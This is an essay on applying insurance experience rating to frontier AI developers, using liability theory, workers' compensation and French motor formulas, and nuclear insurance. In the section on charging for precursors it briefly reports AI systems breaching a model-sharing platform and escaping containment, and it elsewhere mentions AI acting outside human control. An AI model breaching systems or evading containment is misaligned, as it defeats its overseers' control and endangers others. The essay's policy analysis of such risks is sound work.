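# Experience rating of AI developers when a catastrophic loss cannot be collected

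## Why a catastrophic loss cannot be charged, and what is left to deter it

Experience rating sets what an insured party pays by its own past record, not only by the average for its class. Motor insurers charge more to drivers who have made claims, and workers' compensation insurers charge more to employers with frequent staff injuries. The practice is harder to apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers think such models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody could collect the full loss from the developer, either because the damage would exceed everything it owned or because no court or claimant would be left. An insurer would therefore have to charge the developer earlier, based on its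 record of smaller events, while the company still has money and courts still function. No public insurer appears to run such a plan for AI developers yet, so the case for one rests on liability theory and on what older industries have tried.

### How liability deters, and where it stops

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims, and it also deters harm by giving people a financial reason to be careful. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of a driver who skips needless trips and does not text at the wheel because they expect to pay for harm to anyone they hit.

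*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer that is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it may cause. Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. An injurer that must pay for all the harm minimises the same sum, so it chooses that level. But an injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and spends too little on care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, so the threat of damages does not fully deter them.

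Shavell's running example is an electric utility with a nuclear plant. In one version, the utility is worth $200 million and a serious accident would cause $1 billion of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that better operator training costs $1.5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The training reduces expected harm to society by $5 million a year, so the utility should pay for it. But because the utility can lose at most $200 million, its own expected loss falls by only $1 million a year, less than the training costs, so it doesn't buy the training. The same limit distorts its decision whether to build the plant at all, since it compares the profit with only a fifth of the possible damage.

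That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the injurer pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, an injurer that took proper care owes nothing. Training would then remove the utility's entire expected liability, 1 per cent of $200 million, or $2 million a year, and the utility would buy it. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can produce proper care from parties whose assets fall well short of the harm. But the saving shrinks as the accident becomes rarer. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the utility would save only $20,000 a year by meeting the standard, and a court would still have to be able to determine afterwards what the standard had been.

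The effect also occurs outside the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews studies of environmental liability and finds strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. However, a court cannot take money that a firm has already spent on care, which makes care cheaper for a firm near bankruptcy. Trout notes that this matters little when the accident is very unlikely, as are the catastrophes considered here.

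### Insurance and moral hazard

Compulsory insurance looks like the obvious remedy. An insurer agrees to pay for harm up to a limit in return for a premium, the price of cover for a period. The law has to compel the purchase because a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy cover. If the utility bought $1 billion of cover, four-fifths of its premium would go towards damages it could never have paid itself.

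Insurance also creates moral hazard, the loss of the incentive to take care once someone else bears the cost of an accident. If the utility has full cover at a premium that never changes, the training saves it nothing. But a fair premium drops from $10 million to $5 million a year if the insurer verifies the training, so the utility buys it. Shavell concludes that compulsory full cover leads to proper care when insurers can observe care, and to no care when they cannot. In the second case, the public would be safer if the firm were uninsured and had its own assets at risk. Shavell (2005) finds the same difference in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

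Insurers have a few ways around this. They can inspect a firm, refuse cover if it ignores their conditions, or require it to pay the first part of any loss itself, known as a retention. An insurer that cannot observe how careful a firm is can still count its accidents, and experience rating uses that record as a proxy for the firm's conduct.

Governments also create moral hazard, often without charging for it, when they protect companies from losses. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what developers and private insurers cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that companies can count on something like a backstop even where no law promises one, because no government can credibly vow to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without relief. An explicit backstop at least lets the government charge a fee, but the fee reduces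 moral hazard only if it depends on how much care a company takes. The fees that American nuclear operators paid for federal indemnity did not depend on care. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure, so once an operator had settled on a design, running the plant more safely could not lower its fee.

### Three ranges of loss

How much of this system still works depends on the size of the loss. The lowest range covers losses that the developer can pay, alone or with its insurer. AI developers still have little private insurance. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, insurers reportedly cap OpenAI's cover at about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. The most that commercial insurers will cover for any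 one company is uncertain. Weil told AXRP that policies top out at around $10 billion, while Trout estimates that a company can combine several policies to get at most about $20 billion.

Trout then asks which developers a $20 billion judgment would ruin. On 2025 figures, it could well bankrupt several of the younger companies, but it would hardly threaten Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout concludes, with some surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with the incentives of the largest developers. His earlier work had argued that it was. The new conclusion seems right for losses of $20 billion, but it does not hold for losses a hundred times larger. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not as an upper limit on catastrophic losses.

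A government backstop can pay some losses that exceed the developer's means and recover the money later. The American model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes adapting it for AI. After an attack, each insurer first pays a deductible, which the Act sets as a percentage of its premiums. Past a threshold, the federal government pays most of what remains. If total insured losses stay below a limit set by law, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial premiums. The scheme's ceiling is $100 billion a year, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), though Congress could raise it. One official scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion.

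A government can recover the money without deterring the harm. The terrorism surcharges fall on commercial policyholders generally, which makes sense because terrorists can't be charged a premium. An AI developer, however, may well survive the disaster and could be billed for it. If the government spreads the cost across the whole industry, careful developers pay for harm that careless ones cause. Weil sees some merit in this because it gives every company a stake in how its rivals behave, and American nuclear operators already share accident costs this way. But the developer that caused the disaster then pays for only a fraction of the harm, much as the utility did.

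Losses beyond that are uncollectable, meaning that neither the developer, its insurer nor the state could pay them. Weil's benchmark is the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. By Trout's figures, the entire surplus behind American property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion, and the largest technology companies had market values in the low trillions. A government could borrow to relieve the victims of such an event, but it would have little hope of recovering the money from the company that caused it. Other losses in this range would leave courts unable to function. The extreme case is human extinction, and Trout notes that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risk. Governments usually have a fiscal reason to charge for a backstop, which is that they will one day have to pay, but that reason does not apply to extinction because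 no one would be left to pay.

Where these ranges begin and end depends on the developer's wealth and the ceiling that legislators choose, but no ceiling would make it possible to charge a developer for extinction.

### What still restrains a developer

A developer facing an uncollectable loss still has reasons to be careful. Its own people would die too, its shareholders would lose the company, and it has a reputation to keep and laws to obey. How strongly these reasons deter it can partly be calculated.

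Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, a figure Weil uses in the AXRP interview. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them to $80 billion. If the developer has 10,000 staff and a market value of $1 trillion, the staff's expected loss from their own deaths is $100,000 and the shareholders' expected loss is $1 million. The developer therefore bears about $1.1 million of an $80 billion risk, or about one part in 70,000. If its staff valued their own lives a hundred times as highly, its share would still be only about one part in 7,000. Weil would want such a company to wait six months for better safety tools, but few companies of that size would give up six months of sales to avoid an expected loss of $1.1 million.

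The calculation leaves out conscience, which may matter a good deal to people who talk openly about the danger but is not a dependable deterrent. Trout points out that the heads of several AI companies say the race to advanced AI will decide humanity's future, and a person who believes that may feel a duty to win. Even wholly altruistic developers would be a hazard if enough of them acted separately, because a dangerous system could be released if just one of them misjudged the risk.

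The prospect of losing the company's value also deters carelessness less reliably than it seems to. Owners stand to lose future profits as well as present assets, and Trout cites theoretical work by Evans and Gilpatric in which this makes firms more careful, sometimes excessively so, if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If weak profits are the more likely cause, firms take even less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict. A young company burning cash to keep up with its rivals is plainly closer to the second case.

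Reputation works the same way, since a bad name costs a company future profits and can never cost it more than it is worth. It is strongest where customers can notice the defect. They will leave a chatbot that invents facts, but they don't reward precautions against a disaster that has never happened. An accident at one company also hurts its competitors' reputations. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry suffered, and operators had to start policing one another. Before such an accident, each AI developer can cut corners because its competitors would bear part of the reputational damage.

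Regulation is the strongest of the four, because a rule that applies before the accident does not depend on anyone's ability to pay after it. Shavell recommends it for judgment-proof parties, along with criminal penalties. Those penalties can punish people who have no money to lose, but nobody could impose them after a catastrophe that left no prosecutors. Regulation also has limits. A regulator can only require precautions it knows about, and a company that complies pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may still do too much of the dangerous activity. Scholars disagree about how much to rely on regulation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who would use liability only to fill the gaps until proper regulation arrives.

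### Charging for events that do occur

A developer that cannot be charged for a catastrophe can still be charged for the events that tend to come before one. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused actual harm. A near-miss did little or no harm but could have led to a much larger loss in different circumstances. Either one is a precursor if it completes part of a known path to catastrophe. Under the proposal, a public insurer or backstop would record precursors and add a surcharge to what the developer pays. Weil's recent example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's systems. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and broken containment, failures that would also occur in the gravest scenarios. A developer that spends money to avoid another surcharge is therefore likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe as well.

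Related schemes would have courts award extra damages in near-miss cases (Weil) or have a government charge fees based on expert forecasts (Trout). All of them collect payment while the developer is solvent, rather than when it has nothing left or no longer exists. They also share a weakness. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that charging for near-misses does nothing about catastrophes that arrive without warning. A developer with no recorded events pays no surcharge, however dangerous it is.

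An insurer may have two reasons to rate a developer on its record. The first is that the past predicts risk. A company that has let its models escape containment twice is probably more likely than its rivals to do so again, and a fair premium should reflect that. The second is that the prospect of a charge changes how developers behave. These reasons often support the same premium, but they can conflict when a developer suffers a serious breach and then rebuilds its security from the ground up. The old record no longer describes the company, so the insurer should lower the surcharge if it only wants to predict risk. To deter breaches, though, it should keep the surcharge, or every developer will learn that repairs made after a breach remove it.

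Prediction is a weaker reason than deterrence for experience rating catastrophic AI risk. LawAI, a research institute, expects that there will probably never be enough incidents to build an actuarial model for dangers such as AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks. Deterrence can work with rough estimates. Weil argues to AXRP that juries guessing at the size of risks that never materialised can be imprecise, so long as their figures roughly track the risk and are not systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. The same should hold for a public insurer if developers know before they act which events will cost them money and cannot avoid the charge by keeping those events off the record.

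## How workers' compensation and motor plans turn past losses into charges

Rating bureaus and legislators publish the formulas that American workers' compensation insurance and French motor insurance use to turn past losses into premiums, so employers and drivers can work out in advance roughly what an accident will add. Under both systems, a disaster costs the responsible party little more than a bad accident does.

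### The modification factor

The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) collects claims data and rates employers in most American states. It gives each employer a modification factor, which the insurer multiplies by the manual premium, the amount the employer would pay at the average rates for its kind of work. A factor of 1.25 raises the premium by 25%, and a factor of 0.75 lowers it by 25%. Employers must be rated once their premium passes a threshold, which in Texas is $10,000 over two years or an average of $5,000 a year. A new business starts with a factor of 1.

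NCCI divides every claim at a fixed dollar amount, the split point. The part of a claim up to the split point is the primary loss, and anything above it is the excess loss. Evans (2015), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's … Experience Rating Plan*, gives the formula:

modification factor = (*Ap* + *W*·*Ae* + (1 − *W*)·*Ee* + *B*) / (*E* + *B*)

- *E* is the employer's expected losses, meaning what an average employer with the same payroll in the same kind of work would lose over the rating window.
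- *Ee* is the part of *E* that NCCI expects to fall above the split point. The rest, *Ep*, falls below it.
- *Ap* is the employer's actual primary losses.
- *Ae* is its actual excess losses.
- *W* is a weight between 0 and 1, which rises with the size of the employer except among the smallest.
- *B* is the ballast, a sum that NCCI adds to the top and bottom of the fraction to keep the result near 1.

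NCCI counts primary losses in full but only a fraction *W* of excess losses. It fills the remaining share, 1 − *W*, with the class average.

The rating window normally covers three policy years and closes well before the new premium begins. *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance* (O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues, 2024) includes policies that started between 21 and 57 months before the rating takes effect. For an employer whose policies begin each January, the 2027 rating uses the policies of 2023, 2024 and 2025. An accident in June 2025 raises the premium in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and then drops out of the rating. The delay gives insurers time to value the claims, since they need not report a policy's losses until 18 months after it starts.

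In this example, an employer has expected losses of $100,000 over the window, of which $40,000 are excess. *W* is 0.2, the ballast is $50,000 and the split point is $20,000. The table compares three records, two of which have the same total cost.

| | No claims | One claim of $200,000 | Ten claims of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual primary losses, *Ap* | 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Weighted actual excess, *W*·*Ae* | 0 | 36,000 | 0 |
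| Class average for the rest, (1 − *W*)·*Ee* | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Ballast, *B* | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 82,000 | 138,000 | 282,000 |
| Factor (total ÷ 150,000) | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.88 |

The employer with the single claim had twice the losses expected for its class but pays 8 per cent below the manual premium, while the employer with ten smaller claims pays 88 per cent above it.

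Actual rating values give a similar result. NCCI's *Advisory Loss Costs* for Texas, in force since July 2026, sets the split point at $16,000 and, for an employer with $100,000 of expected losses, *W* at 0.16 and the ballast at $32,430. If 42 per cent of the employer's expected losses are primary, as in many Texas classes, the single large claim produces a factor of 0.85 and the ten small claims produce a factor of 1.87.

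The large claim raises the employer's factor even less in Texas, because NCCI counts no more than $113,500 of any one claim. For an accident that injures several people, it counts at most $227,000 in total, and at most twice the split point as primary loss. An explosion that killed fifty workers could therefore add no more than 0.48 to this employer's factor. NCCI also left claims from the COVID-19 pandemic out of the ratings. It makes few other exceptions, and it counts accidents whether or not the employer was to blame.

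O'Brien and colleagues set a separate maximum for the factor as a whole of 1.10 + 0.0004·*E*/*G*, where *E* is the employer's expected losses in dollars and *G* is the average cost of a claim in thousands of dollars. This equals 1.10 plus 0.4 for each claim that NCCI would expect from an average employer of that size. In Texas, where *G* is 7.05, an employer with $10,000 of expected losses cannot go above 1.67, while one with $100,000 could in principle reach 6.77.

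### Why frequency counts for more than severity

The reason for counting accidents rather than adding up their costs is that an accident's cost depends partly on luck. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide for employers, compares two deaths at work. A worker in their twenties who leaves a spouse and three children will cost the insurer far more in survivors' benefits than a worker in their fifties with no dependants, but the difference has nothing to do with the employer's safety. By the same reasoning, according to the guide, an employer with ten small accidents can be expected to cost more in future than an employer with one large accident, because each of the ten could have been worse.

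Rating authorities outside NCCI's system have reached similar conclusions. *WAC 296-17-855*, a rule for Washington State's own scheme, cites actuarial studies in which the excess part of a claim was a weaker guide to future losses than the primary part. *Section VI Rating Procedure*, from Pennsylvania's rating bureau (PCRB), bases the rating on actual primary losses and uses a standard charge to account for losses above the split point.

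NCCI has also tested the idea on its own data. Evans describes how its staff sorted employers by their factors, divided them into five equal groups and looked at each group's losses in the next period. If the factors predict well, the groups with higher factors should have higher losses relative to their manual premiums. After the factors are applied to those premiums, the ratio of losses to premiums should be the same in every group.

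By the mid-2000s the adjustment had begun to leave some of the differences between the groups in place. NCCI had kept the split point at $5,000 while the average claim more than doubled, so a shrinking share of each claim counted at full value. Its staff recalculated the factors for policies from 2006 with other split points. At $5,000, the adjusted premiums left about 8 per cent of the original variance between the groups. At $15,000 they left only 2 per cent, but at $50,000 they left 87 per cent. For the smallest employers in the test, a $50,000 split point more than tripled the variance, so their premiums would have been fairer with no experience rating.

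The tests support a compromise, because the lowest split points also did badly and some information about cost evidently helps. NCCI chose a split point of $15,000 plus inflation. The method for setting *W* and the ballast stayed the same throughout the tests, so a plan designed from the start around large claims might have done better than these figures suggest.

Counting events would be convenient for an insurer of AI developers, since a near-miss may have no cost to add up. But NCCI's reasoning holds only where small and large losses share causes and their size depends on chance. For example, a fall from a ladder may bruise a worker or kill them. If catastrophes at AI developers came from failures that never cause minor incidents, a count of minor incidents would reveal little about the risk of catastrophe.

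### Retrospective rating

An employer's modification factor changes what it pays in later years. Under retrospective rating, the insurer instead goes back and reprices the year in which the accidents happened. Both sides have to agree to this arrangement. The New York Compensation Insurance Rating Board's *New York Retrospective Rating Plan Manual* (2021) opens it to employers that pay at least $25,000 a year in standard premium, which already reflects their modification factor. The basic formula is:

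retrospective premium = (basic premium + converted losses) × tax multiplier

The basic premium pays for administration, safety services and the insurer's risk that losses will exceed what it can bill. Converted losses are the employer's actual losses multiplied by a conversion factor, which covers the cost of handling claims. The tax multiplier adds the taxes and fees the insurer owes on the premium. The insurer and employer also agree on a minimum and maximum premium, each a percentage of the standard premium.

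In the manual's example, the standard premium is $500,000 and the basic premium is $72,500. The conversion factor is 1.12, the tax multiplier is 1.07, and the premium has a minimum of $300,000 and a maximum of $650,000. Six months after the policy year ends, the insurer values that year's losses at $150,000. The formula gives ($72,500 + $168,000) × 1.07, or $257,335, which is below the minimum, so the employer pays $300,000.

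Injuries can take years to settle, so the insurer repeats the calculation every twelve months until it and the employer agree on a final figure. At the second valuation, a year later, the insurer values the policy's losses at $200,000, which raises the premium to $317,255. At the third, the losses have reached $275,000 and the premium $407,135. By then the employer has received two more bills, of $17,255 and $89,880, for a policy year that ended two and a half years earlier. It can reduce these later bills by paying an extra premium at the start, which shrinks at each valuation as the claims mature.

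Between the minimum and maximum premiums, every extra dollar of loss costs the employer about $1.20 (1.12 × 1.07). That is a much stronger incentive than the modification factor provides, but it applies only over a limited range. In the example, the premium starts to rise once losses pass about $186,000 and stops rising at about $478,000, so an employer with $478,000 of losses pays the same $650,000 as one with $50 million. The employer can narrow its exposure further by buying a limit on each claim. A $50,000 limit costs $201,600 before tax, which is more than the year's losses at the first valuation.

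The New York Compensation Insurance Rating Board also excludes terrorism, natural disasters and catastrophic industrial accidents from the losses in the formula. A public insurer could copy the way this plan reopens a past year, so that it could charge a developer for an incident without waiting for its next policy. If it also copied the maximum and the exclusions, it could not expect the plan to deter catastrophes directly.

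### The French bonus-malus scale

French motor insurers apply a simpler scale, which the French Insurance Code sets out in a standard clause. The insurer multiplies each driver's coefficient by a reference premium that depends on things like the vehicle and the area. The coefficient starts at 1. The insurer multiplies it by 0.95 after a year without a claim, by 1.25 after an accident for which the driver was fully responsible, and by 1.125 after one for which the driver was only partly responsible. The coefficient cannot fall below 0.50 or rise above 3.50, and insurers round it down to two decimal places.

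A driver whose coefficient starts at 1 reaches 0.50 after 13 years without a claim, or the ceiling after six accidents with no claim-free year between them. After two claim-free years in a row, the coefficient cannot exceed 1, however high it was before.

The cost of one accident depends heavily on the driver's position on the scale. Suppose the reference premium stays at €1,000 a year. A new driver who causes an accident in the first year moves to 1.25 rather than 0.95, then to 1.18, and drops to 1.00 after two claim-free years. From there the driver follows the same path as without the accident, but three years late. In total, the accident adds €1,930 to the driver's premiums over 15 years.

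A driver who has just reached 0.50 moves to 0.62 after the same accident, then to 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52, and returns to 0.50 in the fifth year. The accident costs this driver €270. A driver who has spent at least three years at 0.50 pays nothing extra, because the code waives the increase for the first accident after that. The waiver makes sense for prediction, since one accident after 16 clean years barely changes a driver's expected risk. It also means that the drivers with the best records face the smallest charge for an accident. On a similar scale, an AI developer with a long clean record could have its first serious incident without any increase in its premium.

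According to Service-Public's *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance*, a French government guide, an accident counts against a driver only if the driver was at least partly liable and the insurer paid compensation. The size of the payment makes no difference. In *Question écrite n° 57525*, the French deputy Reitzer complained to the government that a driver faces the same 25 per cent increase for a dented panel as for a wrecked car, and argued that the increase should depend on how serious the accident was.

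The 25 per cent increase is also lower than the claims figures would justify. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government calculated that insurers apply about eleven 5 per cent reductions for every 25 per cent increase. To balance those reductions, each accident would have to raise the coefficient by about 55 per cent. The government kept the scale, partly because drivers keep their coefficient when they change insurer and so can compare prices easily. Insurers can make up the shortfall through the reference premium, which they set themselves, so drivers without accidents pay part of the cost of drivers who have them.

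### How much weight a record deserves

The French scale adjusts every driver's premium by the same percentages, but NCCI gives a large employer's record more weight than a small one's. Actuaries call this weight credibility, and a short derivation shows where it comes from.

An insurer can estimate a party's true average loss per year as *Z*·*X* + (1 − *Z*)·*m*, where *X* is the party's own average over *n* years of records, *m* is the class average, and *Z* is the credibility. The party's own average can mislead because it contains luck. If luck gives a single year's losses a variance of *v*, the average over *n* years has a variance of *v*/*n*. The average of a large class contains no such luck, but it can mislead because the true averages of its members differ, with a variance of *a*.

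The expected squared error of the combined estimate is then *Z*²·*v*/*n* + (1 − *Z*)²·*a*. It is smallest when *Z*·*v*/*n* = (1 − *Z*)·*a*, which rearranges to:

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = *v*/*a*

The constant *k* is the number of years after which the party's own record gets as much weight as the class average. It is large when results are mostly luck and small when parties differ greatly in risk.

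NCCI's formula has the same form, with expected losses (*E*) in place of years and the ballast (*B*) in place of *k*. Evans rewrites the modification factor as 1 + *Zp*·(*Ap* − *Ep*)/*E* + *Ze*·(*Ae* − *Ee*)/*E*, with separate credibilities for primary losses (*Zp*) and excess losses (*Ze*). Comparing this with the original formula gives *Zp* = *E*/(*E* + *B*) and *Ze* = *W*·*E*/(*E* + *B*).

Credibility also measures the share of a loss that the employer eventually pays. In the worked case above, *Zp* is 0.67 and *Ze* is 0.13. If the premium covers only expected losses and the payroll stays the same, the employer repays 67 cents of each primary dollar and 13 cents of each excess dollar over the three years in which the claim counts, and the insurer bears the rest. Ten claims of $20,000 therefore cost the employer about $133,000 in higher premiums, while a single claim of $200,000 costs it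 about $37,000.

To see what credibility does to a party with few events, it helps to count claims instead of dollars. NCCI divides an employer's expected losses by the average cost of a claim to get an expected number of claims. In Texas the average is $7,050, so the minimum ballast of $32,430 is equivalent to about 4.6 claims. The Texas values then give these credibilities:

| Expected losses over the window | Expected claims | Primary credibility, *Zp* | Excess credibility, *Ze* |
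|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| $100,000 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| $1 million | 142 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| $10 million | 1,418 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The smallest employer in the table would get a factor of 0.88 for three years without a claim, and the next smallest would get 0.61. NCCI defends the difference by arguing that a small employer may go years without a claim and then have one that costs many times its premium. A small employer's clean record is therefore not strong evidence that it is safe.

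A frontier AI developer would expect far fewer events than the table's first row. Suppose an average developer has a one-in-ten chance of a serious incident in three years, and an insurer uses the Texas value of 4.6 events for *k*. Credibility is then 0.1/4.7, or about 0.02. A developer with no incidents would get a 2 per cent discount. A developer with one incident would have had ten times the expected number, yet its charge would rise by only 19 per cent. Even if incidents were rarer, a single one could never add more than about 22 per cent with *k* at 4.6.

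This result depends on *k*, and nobody knows what *k* is for AI developers. For random events, *k* is the square of the ratio of the average rate to the standard deviation of the true rates. The Texas figure implies that employers in a class differ only moderately. If the standard deviation among developers were twice the average rate, *k* would be 0.25 and a single incident would raise the charge to about 3.6 times the average. An insurer that thinks some developers are far more careless than others can therefore justify a large surcharge after one incident, even if its only purpose is to predict losses, but it could not yet confirm that belief with claims data.

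### What these plans take for granted

Estimating *k* requires many comparable parties. NCCI publishes expected loss rates for hundreds of kinds of work in Texas alone, and it can compare each employer with others that do similar work. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five equal developers made up a class, an incident at one would raise the class average by a fifth of its cost, so each developer would be compared partly with its own record. Five companies would also give a very poor estimate of how much developers differ.

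The plans also need frequent losses. By the French government's count, roughly one insurance period in twelve brings an increase, so an insurer with a million drivers soon learns whether its prices are right. NCCI had enough claims to compare five groups of employers, which allowed it to discover that its split point was out of date. Its tests show that past losses predict losses over the next few years, but they provide no evidence that a record of minor injuries predicts an explosion, which is the kind of evidence an insurer of AI developers would need.

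A record also predicts future losses poorly if the insured party has changed since. NCCI uses payroll to adjust for an employer's growth, but it assumes that a roofer's work in 2027 is about as dangerous as it was in 2023. The French Insurance Code lets a driver transfer a discount to a new car only if no usual driver is added. An AI developer can replace its models several times within NCCI's window, and an incident may not affect its premium until the system involved is out of use. The record would still be informative to the extent that it reflected the company's management and security, which change more slowly than its models.

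All of these plans also depend on the insured still being there to pay later, and their designers made a bad record hard to escape. An employer that closes and later reopens gets its old record back, and a French driver who changes insurer must hand over a statement of past claims. In New York, an insurer using retrospective rating can calculate the premium early if the employer files for bankruptcy. But an employer that closes for good never pays the higher premiums, and the insurer must cover its injured workers from other employers' premiums. A workers' compensation insurer can absorb these losses because each is small compared with the total premiums of the remaining employers.

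## How nuclear insurers rate plants that have almost no losses

Insurers of American nuclear plants have to price accidents without many comparable plants or regular claims. The country has 94 operating reactors, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no accident since 1957 has caused public damage beyond the first layer of a plant's liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool of insurance companies that writes this first layer, still rates plants on their record by scoring how well operators run them. ANI's plan is the closest existing one to what a public insurer of frontier AI developers would need.

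### Premiums set by judgement

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what operators can owe the public after an accident and makes them carry insurance up to the cap. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) covers the first $500 million at each site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

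In a report to Congress, the NRC explains that ANI has too few losses to calculate premiums from, so its underwriters rely mainly on judgement. They consider each reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history, which includes radioactive releases, abnormal occurrences and dealings with the regulator. Size and location usually make the most difference, so the premium is higher for a large reactor near a city than for a small one in the country. ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures and applies a credit or a charge. It charges a flat rate where it sees no basis for distinguishing between plants. In 2019, for example, it charged $67,000 per reactor to cover injury claims by people working at the plants.

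Trout counts nuclear insurance as a success in pricing a rare and severe risk, both in total and for individual policies. The record supports this better for the total than for individual policies. ANI's premiums have far exceeded its claims, but serious accidents have been too rare to show whether the plants that paid more were more dangerous. ANI also prices only the first $500 million of an accident, and as Trout points out, that limit protects it from catastrophic losses.

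### A plan that followed losses

The pools that insured damage to the plants themselves once tried to base their rates on their losses. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes the plan they adopted in 1972. Between 1959 and then, they had collected about $47 million in premiums and had losses of nearly $15 million, the largest about $3.5 million. But many policies covered up to $100 million, so a single accident could have cost more than twice all the premiums the pools had ever earned.

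A committee of five actuaries split each loss at $5 million. They assumed that half of all expected loss dollars lay above the split, although no nuclear loss had yet reached it. Records of large fires suggested a smaller share, but the engineers and underwriters thought that radioactive contamination made a disaster more likely. The part of each loss below the split counted in full over a ten-year window. The part above it counted over twenty years, with a weight of *P*/(*P* + *K*), where *P* was the premium collected over the window and *K* was $500 million. This weight was about 0.1 at first, and the actuaries expected it to reach 0.5 around 1982, when the pools would have collected about $500 million.

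As in workers' compensation, one disaster would have raised rates less than several smaller losses. By McClure's figures, a $50 million loss in 1972 would have put rates 6 per cent above standard, while $12 million of losses, none over $5 million, would have put them 12.7 per cent above. Every plant would have paid the increase, because the actuaries made one adjustment for the whole industry. McClure argues that if each plant had been rated on its own losses, rates would either have swung wildly or barely responded to losses.

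The plan also lowered rates after every year without a large loss. In McClure's tests, if no loss passed $5 million, the discount grew to about 16 per cent in 1975 and more than 30 per cent in 1979. A plan based only on losses would therefore have offered its largest discount yet in the year of the industry's worst accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A public insurer that charged AI developers only for actual harm could make the same mistake.

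### The Engineering Rating Factor

ANI introduced its Engineering Rating Factor for liability premiums in 1981. Presentation slides that quote premiums from 2004 describe the method. ANI scores each plant from 0 to 10 in twelve areas of performance, including radioactive releases, unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures and significant events. It averages three years of scores, giving the latest year a weight of 50 per cent, the year before 33 per cent and the oldest 17 per cent. It converts the result into a factor between 0.8 and 1.3 and multiplies the plant's premium by it. The factors leave ANI's total premium unchanged, so surcharges on some plants pay for discounts on others.

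In 2004 the average annual premium was about $725,000. A plant with the best possible score would have paid $580,000 and one with the worst $942,500, a difference of about $360,000. The weights spread the cost of a bad year over three premiums. Suppose an average plant gets the worst possible score for one year and then returns to average. If the factor moves in proportion to the scores, the plant pays about $109,000 extra in the first year, $72,000 in the second and $37,000 in the third, or $217,500 in all.

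ANI still uses the factor, although the areas and weights may have changed. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Groundwater at TVA Nuclear Plants* (2022), an audit of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, describes a factor that ANI recalculates every year from the latest three years of data and uses to redistribute premium according to its view of each plant's risk. One component reflects safety recommendations that a plant has not carried out. In WTW's *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a broker's podcast, Seth Breitmaier of ANI says that a plant's failure to deal with natural hazards can also change its factor and so its premium. ANI's engineers gather much of the evidence. ANI's web page *Engineering* lists finding and evaluating risks for rating purposes among their tasks.

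For more than forty years, ANI has charged operators for what it scores at their plants, even though most of it harms nobody outside the plant. An insurer therefore does not need a history of disasters, or even of claims, to rate one operator worse than another. A public insurer could likewise send its own engineers to inspect AI developers and charge for what they find, including safety work the developers have not done.

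A plan for AI developers would have less reason to copy the fixed total. If every reactor became twice as dangerous, their relative scores would stay the same, and so would their factors. ANI can still raise its basic rates, but the factor alone gives operators no reason to avoid a shared decline in safety. AI developers in a race might well neglect the same precautions at the same time. With only a handful of them in the plan, one developer's surcharge would also become a visible discount for its rivals, which might make them keen to report that developer.

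### Charges that the whole industry shares

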